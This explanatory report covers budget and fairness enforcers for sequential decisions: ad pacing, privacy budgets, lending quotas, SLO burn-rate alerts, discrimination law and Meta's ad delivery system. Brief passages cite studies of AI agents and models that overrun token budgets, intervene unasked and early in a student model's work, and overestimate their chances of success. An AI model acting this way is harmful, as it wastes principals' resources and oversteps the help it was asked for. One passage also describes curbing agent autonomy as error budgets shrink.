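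Advertising systems often combine a strict limit with a looser one. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, compared three ways of doing this in simulations based on auction data from a large platform. Campaigns stopped when their budgets ran out, but they could miss a target for the return on each dollar spent. The first method calculated bids from both constraints together. The second ran a separate controller for each constraint and used the lower of the two bids. The third passed the return controller's bid to the budget controller, which reduced it. To approach the first method's total value, the third had to miss the return target by a much larger percentage. The second came much closer to the first, so the controllers needed only a little coordination.

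### A budget that is never refilled

A statistics office that answers questions about confidential data has a budget for privacy loss. Under *differential privacy*, it adds random noise to each answer so that changing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε measures the privacy loss. In the simplest accounting method, losses add up, so ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each use up a budget of 1. Changing one person's data could then change the probability of a particular set of answers by a factor of up to about 2.7.

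*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced the privacy filter, which stops the analysis before the loss exceeds a preset budget, and the privacy odometer, which tracks the loss without setting a limit. When analysts choose each question and its ε based on earlier answers, any valid odometer must sometimes give a slightly looser bound than a filter. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes filters in terms of the remaining budget. After each question, the remaining budget plus the privacy loss from that question must not exceed the budget that remained before it.

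The office can't reset this budget each month, as it could an advertising budget, because it can't withdraw answers it has already published. The budget also has no natural end date, so there may be no T from which to calculate planned spending. The office could use half of the remaining budget for each answer and never run out, but with the standard method the noise would double each time and the answers would soon be useless.

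A partial exception applies if the office measures what the answers actually revealed instead of adding up the worst cases. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) notes that this realised loss can fall. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and falsely otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely if the truth is yes as if it is no. If the person answers again with fresh randomness and says "no", the two answers together reveal nothing about the truth. However, a system can't rely on the loss falling when it decides whether to accept another question.

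If 0.2 of the budget remains and a question would use 0.3, the office has to refuse it or add enough noise to the answer to use only 0.2. When nothing remains, it has to refuse every new question whose answer would depend on the protected data. It can still repeat published answers or calculate new figures from them, since neither requires going back to the data.

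## What does late correction cost?

Several of the enforcers described so far do nothing until only one way of meeting the requirement is left, and then set every remaining answer. In one simple case, waiting does no harm. Suppose a lender has to accept between 40 and 60 of its next 100 applicants, nobody checks the rate before the last decision, and all changes are equally undesirable. An enforcer that changes an answer only when keeping it would make the target impossible to meet then makes as few changes as possible in every run.

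This enforcer must refuse everyone once it has accepted 60 people, and it must accept everyone who is left once that is the only way to reach 40. Both can't happen in the same month, because the first ends the month with 60 acceptances and the second with 40. So if the software recommends S acceptances and the enforcer turns some of them into refusals, the month ends with exactly 60 acceptances and S − 60 changes. No enforcer can make fewer changes, because each one removes only one acceptance. If the software recommends fewer than 40 acceptances, the same argument gives 40 − S changes.

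This enforcer needs no forecast, and it would make no fewer changes if it knew all the recommendations in advance. In the earlier example, where the lender had to accept exactly two of four applicants, the optimal enforcer makes 0.75 changes on average. That equals the average difference between the number of applicants the software recommends accepting and the target of two.

### What makes delay expensive

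Once some changes cost more than others, waiting can increase the average cost. Suppose the software recommends accepting both of the next two applicants, the lender can accept only one, and changing either recommendation costs 1 or 5 with equal probability. An enforcer that waits must refuse the second applicant, at an average cost of 3. A better enforcer refuses the first applicant if that costs 1 and otherwise waits, which lowers the average cost to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

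The saving grows with the number of opportunities to make the correction. If the software recommends accepting ten applicants and the lender has to refuse one, refusing the first applicant whose refusal costs only 1 lowers the average cost to about 1.004. Waiting for the tenth still costs 3. *Fairness Shields* doesn't measure this saving, because every change in its experiments cost the same.

Some changes can also have more effect than others. Suppose a lender has a 10-point limit on the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, and expects one applicant from group B followed by nine from group A. The software accepts the applicant from B but, on average, only a tenth of those from A. If the enforcer lets the first decision stand, B's rate is 100%, and it must then accept all nine applicants from A, because accepting eight would leave a gap of 11 points. That takes 8.1 changes on average.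 Refusing the applicant from B and then everyone from A takes an average of 1.9.

As shown earlier, decision number t can move a running average by at most 1/t. A lender with a 60% acceptance rate after 100 decisions therefore needs 20 refusals in a row to return to 50%, since 60/120 is one half. With the same rate after 10,000 decisions, it needs 2,000. In general, lowering a rate from μ to p takes t(μ − p)/p refusals. Low targets are especially hard to reach. Lowering a rate from 10% to 5% takes as many refusals as there have been decisions so far.

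These long runs of refusals don't necessarily require more changes than correcting earlier. If the software keeps accepting 60% of applicants, it would have refused 8 of the next 20 anyway, so the enforcer changes 12 answers. Changing one answer in ten from the start would also take 12 changes over the same 120 decisions. But an enforcer that spreads out its changes can look for borderline cases among all 72 applicants the software recommends accepting, while one that corrects late has to refuse the last 12 of them, however strong their applications are.

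If correction starts too late, it fails. Suppose the lender may accept at most 60 of 100 applicants and the software accepts 80%. After 75 decisions, it has accepted about 60 people and has to refuse all of the last 25. One more acceptance takes it past the point of no return, after which no sequence of answers can meet the target. If the lender has accepted k people in t decisions, it can still finish with between a and b acceptances out of T only if

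k ≤ b and k + (T − t) ≥ a

A lender that switches on its enforcer in the last week of the month may already be past this point.

Even a successful correction may not help the people affected earlier. If a lender wrongly refuses ten people from group B in the first half of the month and accepts ten extra people from B in the second half, B's acceptance rate for the month is correct, but the first ten still have no loan.

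Money can be hard to recover too. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, give the example of UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Some recipients find a job without telling the agency, or report the wrong salary, and they rarely pay back the excess. Let p be the probability that someone is receiving money improperly, L the total loss if nobody intervenes, e the share of that loss still preventable, c the cost of a check and w the cost of a false alarm. Their cost model implies that a check is worthwhile on average if

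p × e × L > c + (1 − p) × w

Suppose the improper payments would be 700 euros a month for ten months, a check costs 200 euros, and a false alarm costs nothing beyond the check. After three payments, a check can still save 4,900 euros, so it is worthwhile if the probability p that the payments are improper is above about 4%. After nine payments, it can save only 700 euros, so p has to be above about 29%.

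Small costs can also add up before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) overran their budgets. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step for a few cents each time can spend thousands of dollars. Khan collected only known overruns, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are.

### Correcting too early

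An enforcer that reacts quickly will also correct deviations that later decisions would have cancelled out. Suppose the software accepts each applicant with probability one half, so there is no bias to correct. These are the approximate average numbers of changes in a month of 100 decisions:

| Enforcer | Changes |
|---|---|
| Waits, and has to finish with 40 to 60 acceptances | 0.08 |
| Nudges the running average μ towards 50%, with flip probability 4(μ − 0.5)² | 1.5 |
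| Waits, and has to finish with exactly 50 acceptances | 4 |
| Accepts exactly one person from every pair of applicants | 25 |

The enforcer in the top row makes about one change a year, while the one in the bottom row makes 25 a month, mostly to correct differences that would have evened out anyway.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested whether waiting helps when predictions are unstable. They used records of loan applications at a Dutch bank and traffic fines in Italy. After each event in a case, a model predicted how likely the case was to end badly. One system raised an alarm as soon as this probability passed a threshold. Another could wait until the probability had stayed above the threshold for up to seven events in a row. The researchers tuned both systems on older cases and tested them on the most recent 20%.

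Waiting reduced the average cost in many settings, sometimes by 20% or more, and almost never increased it. In most settings, however, tuning set the delay to zero, so the two systems performed the same. The researchers chose the costs and effects of the interventions themselves, and nobody intervened in the recorded cases. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that waiting filters out false alarms than it does about how much a real bank would save.

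Staff may also be too busy to respond to every alarm. *When to intervene?* (Shoush and Dumas, 2022) proposes ranking open cases by the predicted outcome, the uncertainty of that prediction and the expected effect of intervening. An uncertain case can then wait while staff handle one where they are more likely to make a difference.

Experiments with language models show the same trade-off on individual tasks. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers watched a student model solve brain teasers. Most intervened about 90% of the time and earlier than human teachers did, about 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. They intervened even when the student would have found the right answer without help.

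*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that correcting AI agents partway through a task made results worse where the agents usually succeeded. Where they usually failed, it helped, but only by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The success rate matters because a correction can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Suppose corrections rescue 20% of the runs that would have failed and ruin 10% of those that would have succeeded. If 90 of 100 runs would have succeeded, corrections rescue 2 and ruin 9. If only 30 would have succeeded, they rescue 14 and ruin 3. The paper recommends measuring both rates in a small pilot and not intervening in the early steps.

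Stopping a hopeless run, by contrast, disrupts little. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in failed runs. The leading models tested did not do this well by themselves, because they overestimated their chances of success and kept using tokens on tasks that were unlikely to succeed.

### Burn-in, windows and resets

A designer can limit early overreaction with a grace period, also called a burn-in time. A burn-in that is too short makes the enforcer correct noise, while one that is too long can let a real bias build up, which the enforcer must then correct by the end of the burn-in. Suppose software accepts 80% of applicants and the limit is 60%. An enforcer that waits as long as it can has to refuse the last 25 people in a burn-in of 100 decisions, or the last 250 in a burn-in of 1,000.

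Another option is to apply the requirement only to a rolling window, such as the latest 100 decisions. If the acceptance rate in the window is 60%, each new refusal has about a 60% chance of replacing an acceptance, so about 17 refusals in a row bring the rate down to 50%, even if the lender has made 10,000 decisions. But the rate in a short window fluctuates more by chance, and the refusals stop lowering it once they drop out of the window.

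A reset, which starts the count again from zero each month, also stops old decisions from affecting new ones. However, it ignores any imbalance from earlier months and gives the lender reasons to time decisions around the end of the month. With a cap of 45 loans a month, the lender could make 45 on 31 January and another 45 on 1 February. If it has made only 15 of its 25 permitted mistakes by the last day, it can be careless that day with little risk of exceeding the limit. If it has already made 26, further mistakes that month don't change the result. It could also delay an awkward application until the new month.

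A rolling 30-day cap would prevent the burst of 90 loans in two days. Penalties that grow with the size of a violation would give a lender already in violation a reason not to make it worse. Carrying past deviations into the next month, as the dynamic enforcer does, would remove much of the benefit of delaying an application but bring back the inertia that resets avoid.

Gradual nudging spreads corrections over the whole period, so fewer are needed just before a deadline, but it also makes some unnecessary changes when the software is behaving well. About a third of the 1.5 changes that the gentle nudging enforcer makes in the table above fall on the second applicant, when the running average can only be 0 or 100%. Keeping the enforcer inactive for the first few decisions would avoid most of the unnecessary changes.

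### Error budgets as an early warning

Engineers who run large online services also have to avoid reacting too early or too late. They set a service-level objective (SLO), such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The 0.1% of requests that are allowed to fail is the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to warn engineers while enough of the budget is left for them to act.

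The method is based on the *burn rate*, the observed error rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. With a 99.9% objective, an error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and an error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10, which exhausts a 30-day budget in three days. If a service uses a share f of its budget in w hours, out of a period of P hours, then

burn rate = f × P/w

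Thirty days are 720 hours, so using 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720/1 = 14.4. For a 99.9% objective, that is an error rate of 1.44%, and the whole budget would last 50 hours. Google recommends these starting values:

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page an engineer |
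| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket |

Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, gives the same threshold of 14.4 for the one-hour window.

An alert starts only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the service has used a significant part of its budget, and the short one shows that the problem is continuing. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The five-minute average passes 1.44% within half a minute, but the one-hour average takes about six minutes, so the alert starts then. Once the errors stop, the short average falls below the threshold in about five minutes and the alert ends. With the long window alone, it would continue for nearly an hour.

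Simpler rules do worse than burn-rate alerts. An alert that goes off whenever the error rate reaches 0.1% over ten minutes could do so 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Requiring the rate to stay high for an hour reduces false alarms, but it also delays the response to a total outage by an hour, during which the outage uses 140% of the monthly error budget. A burn-rate alert responds faster to worse problems because a higher error rate pushes the average over the threshold sooner. A total outage sets off the one-hour burn-rate alert in under a minute.

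The method works poorly when there are few requests. A service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% objective can have only seven failures in 30 days. A single failure raises the burn rate for that hour to 100 (Google's text says 1,000) and sets off an alert, although the failure may mean nothing.

With an objective as strict as 99.999%, a total outage uses up the monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before an engineer could respond. Google recommends preventing such outages by design, for instance by releasing a change to only 1% of users first. If the change fails completely for them, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

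The lender could treat its 25 permitted mistakes a month as an error budget. Ten wrong decisions among the first 20 would be a burn rate of 2, or twice the permitted rate, and if mistakes continued at that rate, the budget would run out after 50 decisions. The chance of at least ten mistakes that early is only 1.4% if the true error rate is 25%, but 59% if it is 50%. This warning works only if the lender learns about its mistakes within the month.

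An alert doesn't correct anything, so someone has to decide what happens as the error budget shrinks. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes that companies give AI agents less autonomy as their error budgets shrink. With an objective of 99% over 10,000 decisions, an agent could make 100 bad decisions, including unauthorised actions and cost overruns. If that budget resets every month, an agent that lost its autonomy on the 29th would get it back on the 1st, even if nobody had fixed the problem.

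## Is it right, and lawful, to change one decision to repair a total?

Suppose that late in the month, group A's acceptance rate is well above group B's. One person from each group applies for a loan, their files are identical, and the software recommends accepting both. The enforcer accepts the applicant from B and refuses the one from A. Someone else from A with the same file applied on the first of the month, before any gap had opened, and got a loan.

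Nothing in the refused applicant's file explains the refusal. It depended on a trait the applicant can't change and on strangers who happened to apply earlier, so the lender can't suggest anything the applicant could do better next time. The gap may also have arisen by chance, in which case there was no bias to correct.

It is sometimes acceptable for a decision to depend on the order in which people apply. When the lender reaches its monthly cap, it refuses the next good applicant, and few people would call that discrimination, because it would have refused anyone who applied at that moment. The enforcer's refusal is harder to defend because an applicant from B would have got the loan.

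### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment into a mathematical condition. A rule M gives each person x a probability of each outcome. A distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 states how different two people are for the task at hand, and a regulator might set it. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

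D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. The chances of two applicants at distance 0.05 may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance.

Ordinary lending often fails this test too. If a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 650, an applicant with 650 is certain to get a loan and a nearly identical applicant with 649 has no chance.

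The energy shield described earlier can give people with the same file different chances if they belong to different groups. In the two-group example, an applicant the software would accept has a 77% chance of a loan in group A and a 100% chance in group B. Within each group, people with the same file have the same chance as long as the running gap stays near its target.

Whether an enforcer that takes full control near a deadline meets the condition depends on when the chances are calculated. If people apply in random order, two members of A with the same file have equal chances before the month begins. By the last day, one may be certain to get a loan and the other certain to be refused. The condition applies to a fixed rule, so it doesn't specify when to calculate the chances.

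Individual fairness conflicts with equal acceptance rates only when the groups differ. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in acceptance rates an individually fair rule can produce is the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is the smallest average distance at which their members can be matched. If that distance is 0.05, every individually fair rule keeps the expected gap within 5 percentage points, but at 0.3 some produce a gap of 30 points. Giving everyone the same chance of acceptance would remove the gap but ignore who is likely to repay.

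Dwork and colleagues also show that equal rates can hide unfairness. For example, a firm could satisfy an audit by inviting minority candidates to interviews without trying to choose the strongest ones. An enforcer that only counts acceptances can't detect this.

When groups differ a lot, the paper proposes keeping the condition within each group and relaxing it between them. It matches members of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group at the smallest total distance, and gives them the same chance of acceptance as their matches. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of the disadvantaged group B are strong applicants, and strong and weak applicants are at distance 1. Every strong applicant from B then has a strong match, and a weak one has a 60% chance of a strong match. If the lender accepts all strong applicants from A and no weak ones, both groups have an acceptance rate of 80%,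 but a weak applicant has a 60% chance of acceptance in B and none in A. One argument for such a rule is that the distance may not reflect potential that people couldn't develop because they lacked resources.

Because this rule is fixed in advance, nobody's odds depend on who applied earlier. But the rule equalises only probabilities, so the lender could still miss its limit in a particular month.

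### Ways to reduce the unfairness

The enforcer can limit its changes to borderline cases, where the software's output only slightly favored one answer. An applicant whom the software barely accepted has a weaker complaint if that decision is reversed than one it accepted by a wide margin. In a small group, however, too few borderline cases may arrive before the deadline to repair the total.

A lottery can spread the burden. Suppose the lender expects 12 borderline applicants from A and has to refuse three. It refuses the first with probability 3/12. For each later one, it divides the number of refusals still needed by the number of applicants left. It then refuses exactly three, and everyone has a 25% chance of refusal at the start of the month. But if it refuses the first three, the other nine are certain to be approved, so an applicant's odds still depend on earlier decisions. Draws that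 ignore earlier results would avoid this, but they can't guarantee an exact total. If each applicant had a separate 25% chance of refusal, the lender would refuse exactly three only 26% of the time.

The lender can also leave individual decisions alone and change its general threshold or its recruitment. In the original month, it accepted 30 of 60 applicants from A and 14 of 40 from B. If an outreach campaign had brought in ten more applicants from B and the lender had accepted eight, B's rate would have been 22/50, or 44%, and the gap would have been 6 points. Nobody would have received a different answer because of their group, but a campaign takes time and can't guarantee a result by the end of the month.

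A more direct reply is that fair treatment depends on history, as in Alamdari and colleagues' case for giving the decision-maker a memory. This is convincing when the same people keep coming back, because a customer who had a doughnut yesterday can wait today. In lending, the people refused from A and accepted from B are usually not the ones who gained or lost from earlier decisions. The reply then works only if a lender can owe something to a group as well as to its members.

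### Does meeting the target help the group?

If the lender closes the gap by refusing three more people from A, nobody in B gains. Extra loans to B may not help either, because a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than someone who never got a loan.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for one round of lending. If someone with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x), a loan changes their score on average by

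Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ the change after a default. The model averages this over the whole group, counting zero for anyone refused. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

With those values, a group of 100 people might look like this, if the lender starts with the safest borrowers:

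| People | Chance of repaying | Average score change per loan | Group's average change after lending to this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 20 | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 20 | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 40 | 40% | −60 | −12.75 |

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. To maximise profit, it lends only to applicants in the first row. Lending to those in the second row as well would help the group. But the group does worse than under profit maximisation if the acceptance rate exceeds about 61%, and its average score falls if the rate exceeds about 79%.

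Equal acceptance rates can push a small group past these points. The lender picks the common rate that earns it the most, and most of its profit comes from the larger group, so the rate is close to the most profitable one for that group. Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, or it can make the lender accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal acceptance rates lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and maximising profit gave about the same result as each other, with no decline. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that even equal acceptance rates caused no decline. The researchers chose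 the gains and penalties and didn't observe what happened to real borrowers.

They also found that equal rates are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. As an alternative, they suggest maximising the group's expected score while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the table, this would mean lending to the people in the first two rows, which would halve the lender's profit.

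In the model, whether an extra loan helps the borrower depends on which refusals the enforcer reverses. If the enforcer picks from the 75% row, each extra loan raises the borrower's expected score by 18.75 points. If it picks at random from everyone the profit-maximising lender refused, as the energy shield does, each extra loan lowers the expected score by about 29 points.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds. Equal opportunity left the disadvantaged group further behind in credit scores than profit maximisation did, but gave it many more loans, so which policy is better depends on whether the gap in scores or access to loans matters more. The simulations also showed that equal acceptance rates among qualified people at every step don't add up to equal rates overall, as Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym*. This is the reversal described earlier for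 monthly targets.

Later work has found conditions under which a fairer policy benefits the lender too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare policies that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses. Before deployment, each is a reasonable compromise because no policy is better than another on both counts. After deployment, a fairer policy can be at least as good as another on both counts and better on one.

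The main condition is that applicants from the disadvantaged group at the lender's break-even point must cost the lender less later if it lends to them than if it refuses them. This is plausible if the lender counts only the results of its loans. A borrower who repays becomes more profitable, and if a borrower defaults, the lender can refuse their next application. This condition is enough if the policy never lowers any group's acceptance rate. If the policy may also lower the advantaged group's rate, the lender's gain on one group must outweigh its loss on the other.

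On credit score data, policies that gave fairness little weight did worse than fairer ones under this way of counting costs. But Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender that measures accuracy can also gain when applicants' prospects get worse, because, for example, people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify.

Unfair treatment can also change who applies. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates lending to people who may stop applying if they feel unfairly treated. It finds that lenders face trade-offs between being accurate, being fair and keeping applicants, and that static data don't reveal these trade-offs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) summarizes research on hiring, lending and education and concludes that fairness constraints can help, harm or not affect the groups they are meant to protect, depending on how the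 population responds.

### What the law requires lenders and employers to achieve

Neither American nor European law sets a general limit on the gap between groups. A settlement can set a numerical target, as one between the US government and Meta did. In American law, *disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disproportionately excludes a group without sufficient justification.

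The Supreme Court established disparate impact in employment law in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The employer required a diploma and test results for certain jobs, which disqualified a disproportionate number of Black workers. According to Justia's summary, the Court held that the law requires the removal of arbitrary and unnecessary barriers that operate to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) notes that the worker doesn't have to prove intent. The worker first shows that a practice has a substantial effect on a protected group, usually with statistics. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

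The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, helps with the first step. A ratio of selection rates above 0.8 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not be if the numbers are small. An employer can therefore face legal risk even if an enforcer keeps the ratio at 0.8.

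A balanced total also does not excuse an unfair step in reaching it. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final result was no defence, because the law protects individuals and those who failed the test had still lost their chance of promotion.

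Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, aims to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority, according to The Leadership Conference's critical account, *Trump’s Executive Order*. An executive order generally doesn't change the law, according to Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*, but agencies have since changed their own rules.

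A final rule from the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, effective 10 December 2025. The effect is large because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and HR Dive reports that the Labor Department did the same for its grants.

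The change that matters most to lenders is a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised in April 2026, which ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and takes effect 90 days after publication (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules, and lawsuits over the change were expected, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. For housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact rules and leave the question to the courts (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026).

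In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it and workers can still sue. The four-fifths rule has less protection because it is in the 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC can propose to withdraw. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent such a proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and said that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

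European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has an objective justification. Europe has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

### Which means are allowed

The law may forbid an employer or lender from changing individual decisions to narrow a gap, even for a good reason. In the United States, reversing a decision because of the person's race or sex is disparate treatment on its face.

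There is also a specific ban for employment tests. In the 1980s, the federal employment service ranked candidates' aptitude test scores within their own racial group, so the same raw score could give a Black candidate a higher percentile than a white one. In 1991, Congress made it unlawful to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban is in the same section of the U.S. Code (1995) as the provisions on disparate impact. It forbids an enforcer from lowering one group's threshold on a hiring test.

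The city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the open posts. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. An employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court said an employer may still consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. This favours design-time methods over enforcers, which change results after the people affected have been identified.

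In SFFA v. Harvard (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities. It objected that the programmes had no logical end point and that, because places are limited, favouring some applicants by race disadvantages others. It also repeated that racial balancing for its own sake is unconstitutional. An enforcer that changes admissions decisions to keep racial shares within a range would be hard to distinguish from racial balancing. The case concerned universities, but HR Dive (2026) reports that workplace experts expected it to discourage employers too.

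Guidelines from 1979 described when employers could voluntarily take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance. The EEOC withdrew the guidelines in June 2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). American employers and lenders are therefore under less federal pressure to narrow gaps, and run a greater risk if they use race or sex to do it. It is safer to recruit more widely or to replace a rule with a less discriminatory one that applies to everyone.

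The EU's Court of Justice allows preferences in employment within narrow limits. In Kalanke (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to assess each candidate individually and could choose a man for reasons specific to him. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured candidates of the under-represented sex even if they were less qualified.

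By these standards, an enforcer could use sex to break a tie between equally qualified candidates if someone could still override that preference after considering both candidates. Reversing a decision because a counter has reached its limit would resemble the rule in Kalanke, or the one in Abrahamsson if the candidate who benefited was less qualified. These cases concern employment, so they are only a guide to what the Court would allow in lending.

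### What companies have to measure

An enforcer for group fairness needs to know each person's group, which the law may require, permit or forbid a company to record. American lenders have to collect data on race and sex for most mortgages but generally may not ask about either for other consumer loans. Larger employers have to report their workforce by race and sex, but EEOC (2026) proposed ending those reports in July.

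The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The original provision applied to providers of high-risk systems, who could use such data only if other data wouldn't work and had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. These conditions suit a developer who fixes a model before release better than an enforcer, which needs the data for every new applicant. Sex and age aren't in the specially protected category, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

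Amendments that took effect in July 2026 widened the legal basis for using sensitive data in this way, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, including credit scoring. For systems built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Act requires providers to look for bias and address it, but it sets no maximum gap and doesn't authorise preferences that equality law forbids.

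New York City's Local Law 144 is mainly about measurement. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit reports the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with a published ratio of 0.5, although that figure could help someone sue under other laws.

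The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

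## How have advertising and recruiting platforms done it?

In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit over how it chose who saw housing advertisements on Facebook and its other services. The US government had alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing, but it paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build an enforcer for its ad auctions. The enforcer, called the Variance Reduction System, tracks who has seen an ad so far and changes the ad's bids for the people who might see it next.

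### Comparing two audiences

The system compares each ad's actual audience with its eligible audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria (adults in a certain city, for example) and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The comparison is between shares of impressions, where an impression is one display of an ad to one person. Meta calls the difference "variance", though it isn't the variance of statistics, so "delivery gap" is a clearer name. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

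gap = ½ × Σ | delivered share − eligible share |

where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for an ad for a flat. In the past 30 days, the men saw 20 ads each and the women 30, so women's eligible share is 30,000/50,000, or 60%. If the ad has had 1,000 impressions, half of them to women, the gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 points. Moving 100 impressions from men to women would close it. The benchmark isn't 50%, even though the groups are the same size, because people who use Meta's services more count for more.

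Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't record race, so it uses the method described earlier to estimate race from surnames and postal areas, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. To protect privacy, it counts impressions in batches and adds random noise to each batch's totals. The noise partly cancels out over many batches. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 for each batch of 100 impressions, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 16 after 1,000 impressions (1.6% of impressions) and 50 after 10,000 (0.5%).

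The noise tends to make Meta's results look worse. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so noise can only raise the measured gap for an ad that has none. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the settlement's outside reviewer, used invented data to measure the effect. The average gap was 5.0 points without noise and 6.7 with it. For one ad, 30 measurements of the same impressions gave gaps from 2.9 to 26.3 points.

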